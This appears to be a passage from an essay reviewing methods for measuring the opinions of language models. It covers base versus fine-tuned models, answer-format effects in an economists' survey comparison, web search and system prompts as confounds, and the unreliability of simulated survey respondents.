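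Base models have the opposite problem, in that many of their replies are unusable, as Rozado found. Researchers can have both versions complete the same unfinished sentences, as Tam did, or teach the base model the question-and-answer format with a small set of dialogues on neutral subjects. But *Value Drifts* found that models' stances changed very early in fine-tuning, so researchers would need to check that this training had not altered the views they wanted to measure.

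The answer format also affects results for finished chatbots, and not only in political tests such as OpinionQA. In Gürdal and Torul's data, 16 per cent of the answers from economists who gave an opinion were "strongly agree", compared with 0.1 per cent of the models' answers. The researchers attribute this gap to post-training and try to recover the models' underlying opinions by comparing their written reasons with sample arguments for each option. On average, this method gives each of the five options between 14 and 24 per cent. That is so close to an even split that it may reflect an imprecise method more than underlying opinions. Testing base models would have been a direct way to check whether post-training was the cause, but the study included none.

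Web search can completely hide the effect of the corpus. A chatbot that finds the economists' panel online may repeat the panel's verdict on a statement newer than its training text, which would hide the kind of jump in error that Gemini 1.5 Pro showed. Researchers can switch search off when they use a model through a programming interface, but not always in the finished product. They should also record the system prompt, because a few sentences in Grok's prompt changed its behavior a lot.

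Simulated users may not resemble the people they stand for. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) asked models to answer undisputed questions, such as whether a circle is round, as men and as women. Three versions of GPT-3.5 and Amazon's Titan produced statistically significant differences between the sexes. The simulated opponents in *AI Pandering* may have exaggerated political differences in the same way.

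A simulated public can be wrong on average, too. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, the models predicted that 59 per cent of 100 invented Americans would support increasing immigration. Gallup, which has asked about immigration since 1965, has never found more than about a third of Americans in favour of an increase. Its question lets people choose the present level, which explains part of the gap. Still, a researcher who tested for faithful sampling against these simulated voters would be comparing one model's opinions with another model's guesses about what the public thinks.
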